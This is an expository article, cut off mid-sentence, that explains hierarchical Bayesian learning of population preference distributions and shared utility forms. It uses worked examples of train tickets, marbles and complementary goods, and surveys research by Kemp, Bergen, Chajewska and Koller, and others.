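# Learning how preferences are distributed in a population from individual choices, and predicting new individuals

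## The task and the ideas it needs

Preference learning means trying to infer what people value from what they choose. A learner who observes several people's choices can also learn about the group they belong to, including how much its members care about one thing relative to another, how widely they differ, and whether they all combine their wants in the same way. This knowledge helps most in predicting the choices of someone the learner has barely observed. Marketing researchers use it to forecast what a shopper will buy, and computer scientists have proposed using it to spare patients long questionnaires.

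Suppose a railway clerk sells tickets for two trains to the capital. The fast train costs £10 more than the slow one and arrives an hour sooner. Over some months, the clerk has watched ten regular passengers choose between the trains, several times each. Now the clerk has to predict which ticket an eleventh passenger will buy. This passenger is a newcomer, meaning someone from the same population whose choices the clerk did not use to learn about that population.

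The clerk has two sources of information, the choices of the ten and whatever the newcomer has done so far. *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a paper on questioning new users about their preferences, separates the same two sources. Most of the theory is about how to combine them.

### From a taste to a choice, and back again

A utility function assigns each option a number for how much a person values it. For the trains, it could be the value of the time saved minus the extra fare. A passenger who values an hour at £30 gives the fast train 30 − 10 = 20 and the slow train 0. The £30 is this passenger's taste parameter. A passenger who values the hour at £0 uses the same equation and gives the fast train −10. The type of equation, here a weighted sum of time and money, is the functional form.

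People don't reliably take the option that scores highest on an equation somebody else wrote down. They get distracted, or they care today about something the equation leaves out. So the learner needs a choice rule, a formula that turns utilities into probabilities. The usual one is softmax:

P(choose i) = exp(β × u(i)) / Σⱼ exp(β × u(j))

The sum runs over all the options on offer, and β sets how closely choices follow utility. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows people almost always choose the option with the highest utility. With β = 0.1 per pound, the passenger who values an hour at £30 buys the fast ticket with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 0.88. The probability is 0.50 for someone who values the hour at £10, because the two trains then have equal utility, and 0.27 for someone who puts no value on the hour.

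Suppose each option's utility includes an added random amount, drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), and the person picks the option with the highest total. The choice probabilities are then exactly softmax. *Agentic-Priors* and *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026), a paper on predicting consumer choices, both start from this assumption. Psychologists call this softmax rule the Luce–Shepard rule, and econometricians call it the multinomial logit, usually absorbing β into the taste parameters.

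The choice rule gives the probability of each choice for a passenger with known tastes, but the clerk sees the choice and has to infer the tastes. Bayes' rule does this. It starts from a prior, which is the probability the clerk gives each possible taste before seeing a choice. It multiplies each of these probabilities by the probability that a passenger with that taste would make the observed choice, then rescales the products to add up to one. The results are the posterior. Suppose half of all passengers value an hour at £30, three in ten at £10 and two in ten at nothing. If a stranger buys a fast ticket, the probability that the stranger values an hour at £30 rises from 0.50 to 0.68, and the probability that the stranger values it at nothing falls from 0.20 to 0.08.

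### Three levels and one prediction

The last example assumed that the clerk already knew the population shares. In practice, the clerk must learn them from the same ticket sales that reveal individual tastes. A hierarchical model represents this problem in three levels. The top level contains the population parameters, which describe how tastes are spread over the group. These generate each person's taste parameters, which in turn generate that person's choices. The learner observes only the choices and infers both sets of parameters from them.

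*Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* describes a version in which the population distribution is a multivariate normal. Its population parameters are a mean for each taste and a covariance matrix, which records how much people vary on each taste and which tastes go together. The researcher estimates these jointly with everybody's individual parameters. The learner also needs a prior over the population parameters.

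Write φ for the population parameters, w for the newcomer's taste parameters, D for the choices of the ten, and c for the choice to predict. Before the newcomer has done anything, the predictive probability is

P(c | D) = ∫∫ P(c | w) p(w | φ) p(φ | D) dw dφ

For each population that could have produced the ten passengers' choices, the formula averages the choice probabilities of every kind of person in it, weighted by how common each kind is. It then averages these results across the populations, weighted by how probable each one is given those choices.

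Once the newcomer has made a few choices, h, two of the weights change:

P(c | D, h) = ∫∫ P(c | w) p(w | h, φ) p(φ | D, h) dw dφ

Here p(w | h, φ) is the posterior from Bayes' rule. It is proportional to P(h | w) × p(w | φ), where the population distribution p(w | φ) is the prior. The newcomer's choices also slightly shift the beliefs about φ, because the newcomer is a member of the population too.

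Suppose that after seeing the ten passengers' choices, the clerk is considering two possible populations. In population A, 50 per cent of people value an hour at £30, 30 per cent at £10 and 20 per cent at £0. In population B, the shares are 20, 30 and 50 per cent. The clerk gives A a probability of 0.9. A random member of A buys the fast ticket with probability 0.64 and a random member of B with probability 0.46, so the probability that the newcomer buys one is 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.46, or about 0.63. If the newcomer buys a fast ticket, the forecast for their next purchase rises to 0.73. After three fast tickets in a row, it is 0.83. It can never exceed 0.88, because even passengers who value an hour at £30 buy the fast ticket only 88 per cent of the time.

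### Why strangers are evidence about a stranger

The clerk can learn about the eleventh passenger from ten people who have never met this person because the clerk treats all eleven as exchangeable. People are exchangeable for a learner when their order or identity makes no difference to the learner's probabilities. For example, a clerk who sells one ticket to each of three strangers treats them as exchangeable by finding "fast, slow, slow" exactly as probable as "slow, slow, fast".

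A learner can treat people as exchangeable without treating their choices as independent, and this lets it use the choices it has seen to predict new people. Take a clerk at a new station who doesn't know whether it serves a business district, where 80 per cent of passengers buy the fast ticket, or a university, where 20 per cent do. The clerk thinks the two equally likely, so the first passenger's probability of buying a fast ticket is 0.50. If that passenger buys one, the probability that the station serves the business district rises to 0.8, and the forecast for the second passenger becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If eight of the first ten passengers buy fast tickets, the odds for the business district reach 4,096 to 1 and the forecast for the eleventh is almost exactly 0.80.

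Each sale changed the clerk's forecast by changing the clerk's belief about which station it was. The passengers did not influence one another's purchases, and a clerk who knew the station from the start would have learned nothing about the eleventh passenger from the other ten.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that the example is typical. If a learner's probabilities are exchangeable for a sequence that could go on indefinitely, the learner reasons as though each case were an independent draw from some unknown distribution. For passengers with tastes, this is the population distribution. So anyone who regards people as exchangeable, with no limit on how many might turn up, is committed to something like the top two levels of the hierarchical model, though not to any particular shape for the distribution. This no longer holds when the learner can tell people apart in a way that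 matters, for instance when the learner knows that the newcomer's employer is paying for the trip.

### Overhypotheses and bags of marbles

Knowledge about a population can be more abstract than "most passengers buy the fast ticket". The standard example is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1955 description of a stack of bags of coloured marbles. A learner empties several bags, finds that some hold only black marbles and some only white, and then draws a single black marble from a new bag. One marble would normally be weak evidence about the rest of the bag, but after this experience the learner can reasonably conclude that all of them are black. The conclusion rests on the belief that each bag in the stack is uniform in colour. Goodman called this an overhypothesis, meaning a belief about what kind of individual cases to expect.

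Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned the story into a model with two population parameters. One is the average colour across the stack, which can go by the letter m (they write β). The other, α, governs how uniform each bag is: a small α means that nearly every bag is close to a single colour, and a large α means that every bag has roughly the average mixture. The compositions of the bags follow a Dirichlet distribution with these parameters, which gives a simple rule for prediction. After k black marbles in n draws from a bag, the probability that the next one is black is

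(α × m + k) / (α + n)

The learner behaves as if it had already drawn α imaginary marbles, a share m of them black, before drawing the real ones from the bag. When α is small, one real marble far outweighs the imaginary ones.

| Stack | α | m | Next marble black, new bag | Same, after one black marble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bags of one colour, half of them black | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Every bag about half black | 10 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
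| Bags of one colour, most of them black | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Every bag about a quarter black | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The top two rows start from the same forecast but differ after a single draw. A learner who tracked only the average would treat those two stacks the same way.

Kemp and colleagues put a broad prior on both α and m and estimated them from the data. One of their tests follows a 1983 experiment in which Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked people to imagine meeting one member of an unfamiliar tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. Participants concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but estimated a much lower rate of obesity. Kemp and colleagues gave their model data on 20 invented tribes of 20 members each. Skin colour was uniform within every tribe, while obesity rates ran from 10 to 40 per cent. After one brown-skinned member of a new tribe was added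 to the data, the model's expected share of brown-skinned members in that tribe was 0.99. For a comparison model with α and m fixed at their prior averages of 1 and 0.5, the formula gives (0.5 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.75.

The model matches human judgement only in pattern. The modellers invented the 20 tribes, and nobody knows what evidence the participants had gathered about tribes over their lives. A learned prior also does not always predict real choices better than a fixed one. *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (2026) reports a test that used people's early choices among cameras to infer their tastes and predict their choices 13 to 16. A fixed broad prior predicted best when few choices had been observed, and the learned prior predicted best only when nine to twelve had been.

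Drawing one marble from each bag gives no information about α, because the chance that the first marble is black is m whatever the value of α. Someone who draws one marble from each of a thousand bags will know m very well but will have learned nothing about uniformity. A second draw from the same bag does give information about α. If m is one half, two marbles from the same bag match with probability 0.95 when α is 0.1 and 0.55 when α is 10, so each matching pair favours the smaller value by a factor of 1.75. Thirty-two matching pairs from 32 bags favour it by about 60 million to one.

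An overhypothesis can also apply to colours that the learner has never seen. *Hierarchical models*, a chapter in an online textbook on probabilistic models of the mind, gives an example with six blue marbles from one bag, six green from another and six red from a third. After a single orange marble is drawn from a fourth bag, the model strongly predicts more orange from it. For a fifth bag, from which nothing has been drawn, the model predicts nearly equal chances for each colour. Kemp and colleagues point out that "every bag is uniform" and "every bag is all black or all white" fit Goodman's original stack of bags equally well. If a green marble then comes out of a new bag, a learner with the first belief expects the rest of that bag to be green, while a learner with the second has no idea what to expect.

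In the station example, each bag is a person, each marble is one of that person's choices, and the stack is the population. The average colour is the overall share of fast tickets, and uniformity is how consistent each passenger is. When m is near one half, a small α describes a polarised population, in which most people have strong tastes in opposite directions, while a large α describes passengers who are much alike and all waver. Kemp and colleagues also allow a separate α for each feature, so a learner can discover that people differ sharply over speed but hardly at all over, for example, window seats.

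The analogy fails in one respect, because a bag's composition is fixed but a passenger's chance of buying the fast ticket drops when the fare rises. Taste parameters and a choice rule must replace the composition, because they give a probability for any pair of trains at any price, including pairs and prices nobody has yet been offered.

### Where the method comes from

Econometricians were the first to work on this problem, using choice models whose coefficients vary randomly from person to person. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, in *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children*, trace these models to the work that won Daniel McFadden a Nobel prize. The main one is the mixed logit, which combines a softmax choice rule with a population distribution of taste parameters. Given a suitable distribution, it can approximate the choices of essentially any varied population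 of utility maximisers. This flexibility helps when data are plentiful, but the model predicts very little until something narrows down the distribution. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* credits the two-level Bayesian version, in which individual coefficients follow a normal distribution, to Greg Allenby and Peter Rossi's 1998 work and a later book by Rossi and colleagues.

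Researchers in preference elicitation, the study of how to ask people what they value, had a practical reason to learn how preferences are distributed, because interviews are slow. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller 2013, first presented in 2000) studied decisions about prenatal testing. A full description of that problem has 108 distinct outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones, and interviews covered about ten an hour. Chajewska and Koller therefore treated a person's utilities as random variables and learned their distribution from people who had already been interviewed. They assumed several subpopulations, each with its own normal distribution and its own way of splitting the utility function into smaller parts. On data from 51 women, models with three subpopulations scored best, and models in which the subpopulations split the function differently scored better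 than those in which they all split it the same way. Chajewska and Koller say the sample is too small to show the true structure. They also learned the distribution from stated valuations, given through rating scales and hypothetical gambles, rather than from choices.

Cognitive scientists used the same mathematics to describe how people infer each other's preferences. Lucas and colleagues applied the mixed logit to young children's guesses about what others like. Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, in *Learning Structured Preferences*, extended it to bundles of goods that work together, and tested it on adults' predictions. Evans's 2015 MIT doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, has a chapter on combinations of goods and another on a problem that the station example leaves out. When people hold false beliefs or plan inconsistently, their choices are poor guides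 to what they want.

Neither of the earlier psychological models learns the top level. Lucas and colleagues give every person's tastes a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance that the modeller sets. Bergen and colleagues also start from a given prior, and say that they don't model how anyone learns that bicycle wheels and frames go together. Kemp and colleagues had shown how to learn at that level, but for marbles and categories rather than preferences. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how people learn each other's values, uses people's choices and predictions to select one utility function from 526 candidates, and then uses that function to estimate the full distribution of social preferences in the population.

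### A shared form and a characteristic spread

Those two steps correspond to two regularities a population can have. Its members may share a functional form, so that the same type of equation describes everyone even though their taste parameters differ. Those parameters may also be distributed in a characteristic way, whether bunched around one value, scattered widely, or concentrated at two extremes.

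An example from Bergen and colleagues uses bicycle parts to show how different the consequences are. Suppose someone has A wheels and B frames, and let their taste parameter a lie between 0 and 1. If people treat the goods as substitutes, utility is a weighted sum, a × A + (1 − a) × B. If they treat them as complements, which are useful only in the right proportion, utility is the smaller of a × A and (1 − a) × B. When a is one third and the person has two wheels and one frame, two more wheels raise the weighted sum from 1.33 to 2 but leave the minimum at 0.67, because there is no second frame to put them on. A learner who knows that everyone in the population wants complete bicycles can therefore predict that spare wheels won't appeal to a newcomer who has never made a choice. Knowing how preferences are spread across the population may add nothing at that stage. In a polarised population,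 it leaves the forecast for a newcomer near one half and helps only after the first choice or two.

The form of the equation also has to be settled before the spread of a can be interpreted. When a is one third, the weighted sum implies that a wheel is worth half as much as a frame, while the minimum implies that the person wants two wheels for every frame. A learner with the wrong equation could estimate the distribution of a very precisely and still misdescribe people's preferences.

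## Choosing a utility function and learning the form people share

The modeller can often choose an equation from knowledge of the goods, as with wheels and frames. When the goods are unfamiliar, the learner can treat the functional form as another unknown and infer it from the population's choices. As with the bags of marbles, if everyone in a group combines two goods in the same way, each person's choices are evidence about the equation that will describe the next person.

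### Three ways to combine two goods

Economists write a bundle as (A, B), meaning A units of one good and B units of another. Bergen and colleagues use three standard utility functions, each with a single taste parameter a between 0 and 1.

Two of them appeared in the bicycle example. The weighted sum, a × A + (1 − a) × B, suits substitutes, which are goods that can each do the same job alone, like two brands of cherry soda. Another can of one brand adds the same utility no matter how many cans of the other brand the person has. The minimum, min(a × A, (1 − a) × B), suits complements, such as the wheels and the frame.

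The Cobb–Douglas form, named after the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas, describes goods that work best in a certain ratio but are still useful in others:

u(A, B) = A^a × B^(1 − a)

Bergen and colleagues give the example of a holiday divided between the beach and a cruise. A mixture is best because a whole holiday on the beach might get boring. An extra day of either kind still improves the trip, but each extra day on the beach adds less than the one before unless the cruise gets longer too.

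With a set to one half, the three forms value four bundles as follows.

| Bundle | Substitutes | Complements | Cobb–Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (4, 2) | 3 | 1 | 2.83 |
| (6, 2) | 4 | 1 | 3.46 |
| (5, 0) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Across the first three rows, each additional pair of units of the first good adds 1 to utility under substitutes and nothing under complements. Under Cobb–Douglas, the first additional pair adds 0.83 and the second adds 0.64. A bundle with only one of the goods, as in the last row, distinguishes substitutes from the other two forms but doesn't distinguish those two from each other. The last row also shows a weakness of the Cobb–Douglas formula, which assigns zero utility to five days on the beach with no cruise.

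The weight a also has the opposite effect in Cobb–Douglas from the one it has for complements. When a is one third, a person with the complements form wants two units of the first good for every unit of the second, while a person with the Cobb–Douglas form who is filling a bundle of fixed size wants one unit of the first for every two of the second.

Economists also define complements using prices instead of a utility function. As Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya state it, two goods are complements if a rise in the price of one must reduce demand for the other. They show that, for a buyer with a fixed money income, the preferences that satisfy this definition form a class with the minimum at one extreme and Cobb–Douglas at the other. Cobb–Douglas is the borderline because a buyer with Cobb–Douglas preferences spends a fixed share of income on each good, so the price of one has no effect on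 purchases of the other.

The price definition cannot be used when goods are free. Manzini, Mariotti and Ülkü (2014), in *Stochastic Complementarity*, give online newspapers and public attractions as examples. They look for a definition that needs only observed choices and does not assume that people are rational, and find that the intuitive properties of such a definition conflict. A learner who assumes a utility function and a choice rule avoids this difficulty, since choices between bundles can then reveal the form without price changes.

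### Scoring a form by what it predicted

Bayes' rule applies to forms just as it does to tastes:

P(form | choices) ∝ P(form) × P(choices | form)

A form doesn't give a choice any definite probability until the weight a has a value, and the learner doesn't know anyone's weight. So the last term has to be an average over all the weights people might have. For one person's choice c it is

P(c | form) = ∫ P(c | a, form) p(a) da

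where p(a) is the population distribution of the weight. If the learner knows that distribution, the results for different people multiply together. Statisticians call the result the marginal likelihood.

The marginal likelihood penalises flexibility because it is an average over a form's parameter values. A flexible form can fit almost any set of choices with the right values, but most other values would have led to different choices, which lowers the average. The probabilities a form gives to all possible sets of choices must add up to one, so a form that allows for many of them can't give a high probability to each.

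Researchers often use a shortcut called the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which replaces the average with the best fit and a penalty for each parameter. It equals k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L), where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations and L is the probability of the data at the best-fitting parameter values. A lower BIC is better, so an extra parameter is worth adding only if it multiplies L by more than the square root of n, which is a factor of ten for 100 observations. *Inferring Hidden Motives* used BIC to choose among its 526 utility functions.

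### Five customers and a newcomer

Suppose a market stall sells two kinds of unlabelled can. A visitor thinks they are equally likely to be two brands of varnish, which would be substitutes, or resin and hardener, which make glue only when mixed. Three of five customers choose between two cans of each kind, (2, 2), and five of the first kind, (5, 0). The other two choose between (2, 2) and (0, 5). All five take (2, 2).

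To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that nobody makes mistakes. Assume also that, under either form, the weight a varies between customers according to the Beta(2,2) distribution that Bergen and colleagues use. Its density is a symmetrical hump between 0 and 1, and the share of people whose weight is below x is 3x² − 2x³.

If the cans are complements, a bundle missing one kind has zero utility and (2, 2) has positive utility, whatever the weight. The complements form therefore gives each of the five choices a probability of 1.

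If they are substitutes, (2, 2) has a utility of 2 for everyone, while (5, 0) has a utility of 5a. Only customers with a weight below 0.4 would take (2, 2), and their share is 3 × 0.16 − 2 × 0.064 = 0.352. If the alternative is (0, 5), only customers with a weight above 0.6 would take (2, 2), and by symmetry their share is also 0.352.

The substitutes form gives the five choices together a probability of 0.352⁵, or 0.0054. The two forms started out equally likely, so the probability of complements rises to 1 / (1 + 0.0054), or about 0.995.

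A newcomer now has to choose between (2, 2) and (5, 0). Before watching anyone, the visitor would have given (2, 2) a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.352 = 0.68. After watching the five customers, the visitor gives it 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 0.352 = 0.997. The whole improvement in the forecast comes from learning the form. The visitor has learned almost nothing about any individual's weight, since under complements everybody would have chosen as the five customers did.

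Both forms have one parameter, so counting parameters would not have distinguished them, but they differ in how widely they spread their probability. Five customers choosing between two bundles can produce 32 patterns of choices. The complements form puts all its probability on the pattern that occurred, while the substitutes form gives some to every pattern, including 0.114 to the one in which all five customers take the lopsided bundle. The complements form was also easier to refute, because a single customer taking five identical cans would have ruled it out.

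Real customers make mistakes, so suppose each takes the less preferred bundle 5 per cent of the time. The complements form then gives each choice of (2, 2) a probability of 0.95, and the substitutes form gives it 0.37. Five such choices favour complements by about 117 to 1, compared with 185 to 1 without mistakes. If a sixth customer then takes a lopsided bundle, the evidence still favours complements, but the odds fall to about 9 to 1 and the probability of complements to 0.90.

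The example also assumes that everyone's utility function has the same form. This is reasonable for cans of resin, because whether the glue sets depends on chemistry. It is less clearly reasonable for a holiday, where one person may want a balance of beach and cruise and another may want as many days away as possible. Suppose the visitor instead believes that an unknown share of customers treat the cans as complements and the rest as substitutes, with every share from none to all equally likely at first. The forecast for the newcomer again starts at 0.68, but after the same five choices it reaches only 0.86. Much of the confidence in the 0.997 forecast therefore comes from assuming that the newcomer shares everyone else's form.

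### When a common taste looks like a common form

The visitor was lucky that the customers saw two different lopsided bundles. If all five had seen only (5, 0), the visitor would have done the same arithmetic and still arrived at 0.995. But that result would have depended entirely on the assumption that weights follow Beta(2,2), and a learner studying a new population usually doesn't know how its tastes are distributed.

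Suppose the cans are varnish and nearly everyone prefers the second brand. If the weights follow a Beta(2,18) distribution, their average is 0.1, and 99.9 per cent of people have a weight below 0.4. The probability that five people from this population all choose (2, 2) over (5, 0) is 0.996. If the goods were complements, it would be 1, so these choices hardly distinguish the two explanations.

The two explanations also give the same prediction for any newcomer choosing between (2, 2) and (5, 0), so the visitor could keep forecasting correctly without ever discovering the mistake. The predictions differ when (0, 5) replaces (5, 0). A person who wants glue will still take (2, 2), while almost everyone in the varnish population will take the five cans of their favourite brand.

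Showing some people (5, 0) and others (0, 5) removes most of the ambiguity, provided that their tastes don't affect which bundle they see. Under the substitutes form, each of the first three choices requires a weight below 0.4, and each of the other two requires a weight above 0.6. The five choices are most probable if 60 per cent of the population strongly prefers the second kind of can and 40 per cent the first, and even then their probability is only 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.035. So a visitor who starts with even odds between the forms should end up with a probability of at least 0.967 for complements, whatever they believe about the distribution of weights under substitutes. A single customer who chose (2, 2) over both (5, 0) and (0, 5) would rule out substitutes, because no weight is both below 0.4 and above 0.6.

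The five choices don't separate complements from Cobb–Douglas, because both forms give each choice a probability of 1. If all three forms had started out equally likely for the visitor, complements and Cobb–Douglas would each have ended with a probability just under one half. A less extreme comparison, such as (3, 3) against (9, 2), separates them better. With Beta(2,2) weights and no mistakes, 65 per cent of people with the complements form would choose (3, 3), compared with 18 per cent with Cobb–Douglas and 6 per cent with substitutes.

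Supermarket records contain the same confound on a large scale. Customers often buy baby formula and nappies on the same trip because both appeal to parents, but if the shop runs out of formula, the parents still want nappies. *SHOPPER* (Ruiz, Athey and Blei, 2017) presents a model that can distinguish such pairs from true complements, such as taco shells and taco seasoning. In the model, a customer fills a basket one item at a time, choosing each item with softmax probabilities. An item's utility depends on the customer's tastes and sensitivity to price, the season, and how well the item goes with what is already in the basket. Tastes differ between customers, but the terms for how items go together are the same for everyone, so they act as the shared part of the utility function.

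Price changes let the model separate these influences. If formula becomes more expensive and nappy sales hold steady, the two are not complements, however often they appear in the same basket. If taco shells become more expensive and fewer people buy the seasoning, the shells and seasoning probably are complements. Ruiz and colleagues fitted the model to a grocery chain's purchase records for nearly 6,000 items. It predicted held-out purchases, including those made at unusual prices, better than the econometric and machine-learning models they compared it with.

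Substitutes were harder to find. Customers rarely buy any given pair of items together, so a pair's absence from most baskets is weak evidence that the items are substitutes. Ruiz and colleagues looked for items that combine with other products in similar ways, as two brands of taco shell both go with beans and tomatoes. Hot dogs and buns also fit this description but are complements, so the researchers had to exclude complementary pairs.

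### Whether people reason with these forms

Bergen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary people use something like these three forms when they predict each other's choices. In one of their scenarios, John is booking a holiday and chooses a package with three beach days and four cruise days over an equally priced one with four beach days and two cruise days. The next year he chooses between a package with five days of each and one with eight beach days and two cruise days. Participants had to say which he should take.

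The probability that John takes the balanced package depends on the form of the utility function. We again assume that nobody makes mistakes and that weights follow Beta(2,2). Under substitutes, John's first choice implies that his weight on beach days is below two thirds, and he will take the balanced package if that weight is below one half, so the probability is 0.50 / 0.74 = 0.68. Under Cobb–Douglas, the same reasoning gives 0.93. Under complements, every weight that explains his first choice also makes him choose the balanced package, so the probability is 1.

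The experiment used 11 such scenarios. The goods were meant to fit Cobb–Douglas in three of them, to be substitutes in four, and to be complements in four. Each scenario came in 16 numerical conditions with different bundle sizes, so the experimenters could hold the numbers fixed and change only the goods. The 480 participants, recruited online, each answered questions about five or six scenarios.

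The experimenters then calculated what the model would predict under each form and how closely this correlated with people's answers. They allowed for mistakes with a softmax rule, setting β to 15. They also tested simple rules of thumb that involve no utilities. The "max" rule assumes that the person has a favourite good and takes the bundle with more of it. The "crude ratio" rule treats the ratio in the first chosen bundle as ideal and takes whichever new bundle comes closer to it. Averaging the reported correlations over the scenarios of each kind gives these figures:

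| Scenarios | Cobb–Douglas | Substitutes | Complements | Max rule | Crude ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas (3) | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Substitutes (4) | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Complements (4) | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

People clearly treated complements differently from the other goods. The complements form fitted best in three of the four complements scenarios, with correlations of 0.86 or 0.87, compared with 0.23 to 0.41 for the substitutes form. The substitutes form fitted best in all four substitutes scenarios.

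The answers gave no evidence that people distinguished Cobb–Douglas goods from substitutes. In two of the three Cobb–Douglas scenarios, the substitutes form fitted the answers better than the Cobb–Douglas form. In the third, Cobb–Douglas tied with complements at 0.80. People may reason with two categories: goods that have to be used together and goods that don't. But with only three such scenarios, it is also possible that participants didn't see the goods as the experimenters intended.

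The rules of thumb are a more serious difficulty for the theory. In nine of the 11 scenarios, the better of the two rules matched or beat the intended utility function. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the rules, since it uses whichever did better in each scenario, and the experimenters had already picked these two out of three for their high correlations. But they had also tuned the utility model to the answers. In the theory's favour, the utility functions captured how people's confidence varied between choices better than the rules did. Bergen and colleagues suggest a sharper test with bundles of different total sizes, because the utility functions favour the bigger bundle, other things being equal, and the rules don't always.

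For each scenario, the experimenters gave nearly all the model observer's prior probability to the form they thought appropriate, so the observer did not learn its prior over the forms from a population. The participants already knew about bicycles and holidays. The experiment therefore tests how people use knowledge of a shared form, not how they acquire it. Evans returned to combinations of goods in his thesis, where he compared Bayesian inference about agents' preferences with data from two applications.

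The market example shows one way to add the missing step. The learner scores each form on everyone's choices together and uses the result as a prior for the newcomer. The mathematics of Bergen and colleagues allows this because, as they point out, their method works with any utility function that has parameters. They also warn that the number of possible functions is enormous, so somebody still has to decide which ones to consider.

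### Discovering structure in a database

Chajewska and Koller learned the form of the utility function from a population, and they searched far more than three possible forms. They wanted to find which features of an outcome people value separately and which they value in combination.

Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2024), in *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making*, give a simple example with cars. A buyer wants a Ferrari to be red but a Porsche to be blue, so no single number can express how much this buyer likes red. The buyer also wants black seats in a red car and white seats in a blue one. The make of the car and the colour of the seats don't affect each other directly, however, so the utility function can still be split in two:

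u(make, body, seats) = u₁(make, body) + u₂(body, seats)

The parts are called subutilities. If each involved only one feature, the function would be fully additive, and red paint would add the same amount to every car's utility. The two subutilities in the buyer's function overlap because both involve body colour. This more general structure is called generalised additive independence.

Such a split reduces the number of values a learner has to find. Three makes, three body colours and two seat colours give 18 possible cars, but a fully additive function has six free parameters and the buyer's function has 12. The reduction grows with the number of features. In an example from Chajewska and Koller, four features with three values each give 81 outcomes, but 17 parameters are enough if one feature contributes independently and the other three form two overlapping pairs.

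The same utility function can often be split into subutilities in several ways. For example, adding a constant to one subutility and subtracting it from another has no observable effect. Herin and colleagues make the split unique by requiring each subutility to average to zero over each of its features. Their method learns from ratings of whole alternatives and can find groups of features of any size, but it learns the utility function of a single decision maker. Chajewska and Koller remove duplication between subutilities by building them all from one set of non-overlapping components, and they learn from many people at once.

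The application was prenatal testing, where an outcome has five features: the type of test, whether the fetus has Down's syndrome, whether the pregnancy is lost, what the woman knows about the fetus, and whether she can have another pregnancy. Asking a woman to value all 66 realistic outcomes would take more than six and a half hours. Practitioners also told the researchers that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions. Earlier studies had used linear regression to look for fully additive utilities and rarely found them, so interviewers usually went back to asking about every outcome.

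In the model, each subpopulation has its own split and its own normal distribution of subutilities. A woman's answer about an outcome is the sum of the relevant subutilities plus random error. The database records only the answers, so the method has to infer both the splits and each woman's subpopulation.

For any proposed set of splits, the method first fits the distributions. It starts from provisional values and calculates the probability that each woman belongs to each subpopulation, along with her likely subutilities. It then re-estimates the distributions from these results and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

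Next it scores the proposal by its marginal likelihood, the same kind of average used earlier to separate glue from varnish. This score can't be computed exactly when the subpopulations are hidden, so Chajewska and Koller use an approximation that fills in the hidden information with estimates and then corrects for using them.

There are too many possible splits to try them all, so the method searches in small steps. Each step adds a feature to a subutility, removes one, or starts a new subutility with a single feature. The method refits and rescores the model after each change, and keeps a change that raises the score. This can end at a structure that scores higher than its neighbours but isn't the best overall, so the search restarts several times from random points.

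To see how much data the method needs, Chajewska and Koller ran it on artificial populations with a known structure, using three features and 12 outcomes. With a single population, it always found the right structure in the end, but the amount of data required varied a great deal:

| True structure | People needed |
|---|---|
| Fully additive | 2 at most |
| Two overlapping pairs of features | 100 to 750 |
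| No split possible | 200 to 500 |

The additive result in the first row comes from a small sample, so it is poor evidence that people's utilities really are additive. With very few people, the penalty for flexibility outweighs everything else and the method favours the simplest structure. Chajewska and Koller acknowledge that this is a well-known bias of Bayesian learning.

With two subpopulations, the method needed far more people. Given 10 to 100, it always inferred that one subpopulation was fully additive and the other had no split, regardless of the true structure. Given 1,000 to 5,000, it found either the correct structure or one that differed by a single feature in one subutility.

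These tests limit what one can conclude from the real data. Of the 70 women in the study, 51 had completed the interview, in which they valued 22 outcomes by each of two methods. The learned structures linked the value of avoiding a pregnancy loss to Down's syndrome and to the chance of another pregnancy, which is plausible. Models that gave subpopulations different structures also scored highly, and Chajewska and Koller take this as support for the view that such subpopulations exist. But 51 is within the range of sample sizes at which their method reported different structures in artificial data even when the two subpopulations had the same one. The real problem also had more features, and the best models had three subpopulations. The finding could be correct, but the method would probably have produced something similar from 51 women who all shared the same structure.

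If the structure is right, the interviewer needs only as many answers from a new person as there are parameters, and can calculate the other valuations from those. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives an example of a split for prenatal testing that reduces 108 possible outcomes to 27 parameters. The split is illustrative and was not learned from the 51 women. At ten answers an hour, 27 answers would take under three hours. That is still too long for most patients, and the paper then uses the learned distribution to choose which questions to ask.

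A new person may not share the structure learned from other people. Chajewska and Koller therefore recommend asking a few questions whose answers the model can predict. If the person's answers don't match the predictions, the calculated valuations may also be wrong.

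## Choosing the shape of the distribution and learning that tastes are polarised

Once the learner has identified the equation that describes people, it must still estimate how their taste parameters are distributed. As with the bags of marbles, the average isn't enough, because a polarised population and one full of waverers can have the same average.

### Ten people who each choose twice

Suppose each person picks A over B with a personal probability p, and p varies across the population according to a Beta(a, a) distribution, as in the varnish example, where a was 2. When a is 0.2, p is concentrated near 0 and 1, with about a third of people choosing A less than one time in ten and another third more than nine times in ten. When a is 1, every value of p is equally common. When a is 5, about 80 per cent of people have a p between 0.3 and 0.7, so most people are close to indifferent. The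 learner starts by assigning a probability of one third to each of these three values of a.

The probability that a random person chooses A twice is the average of p² over the population:

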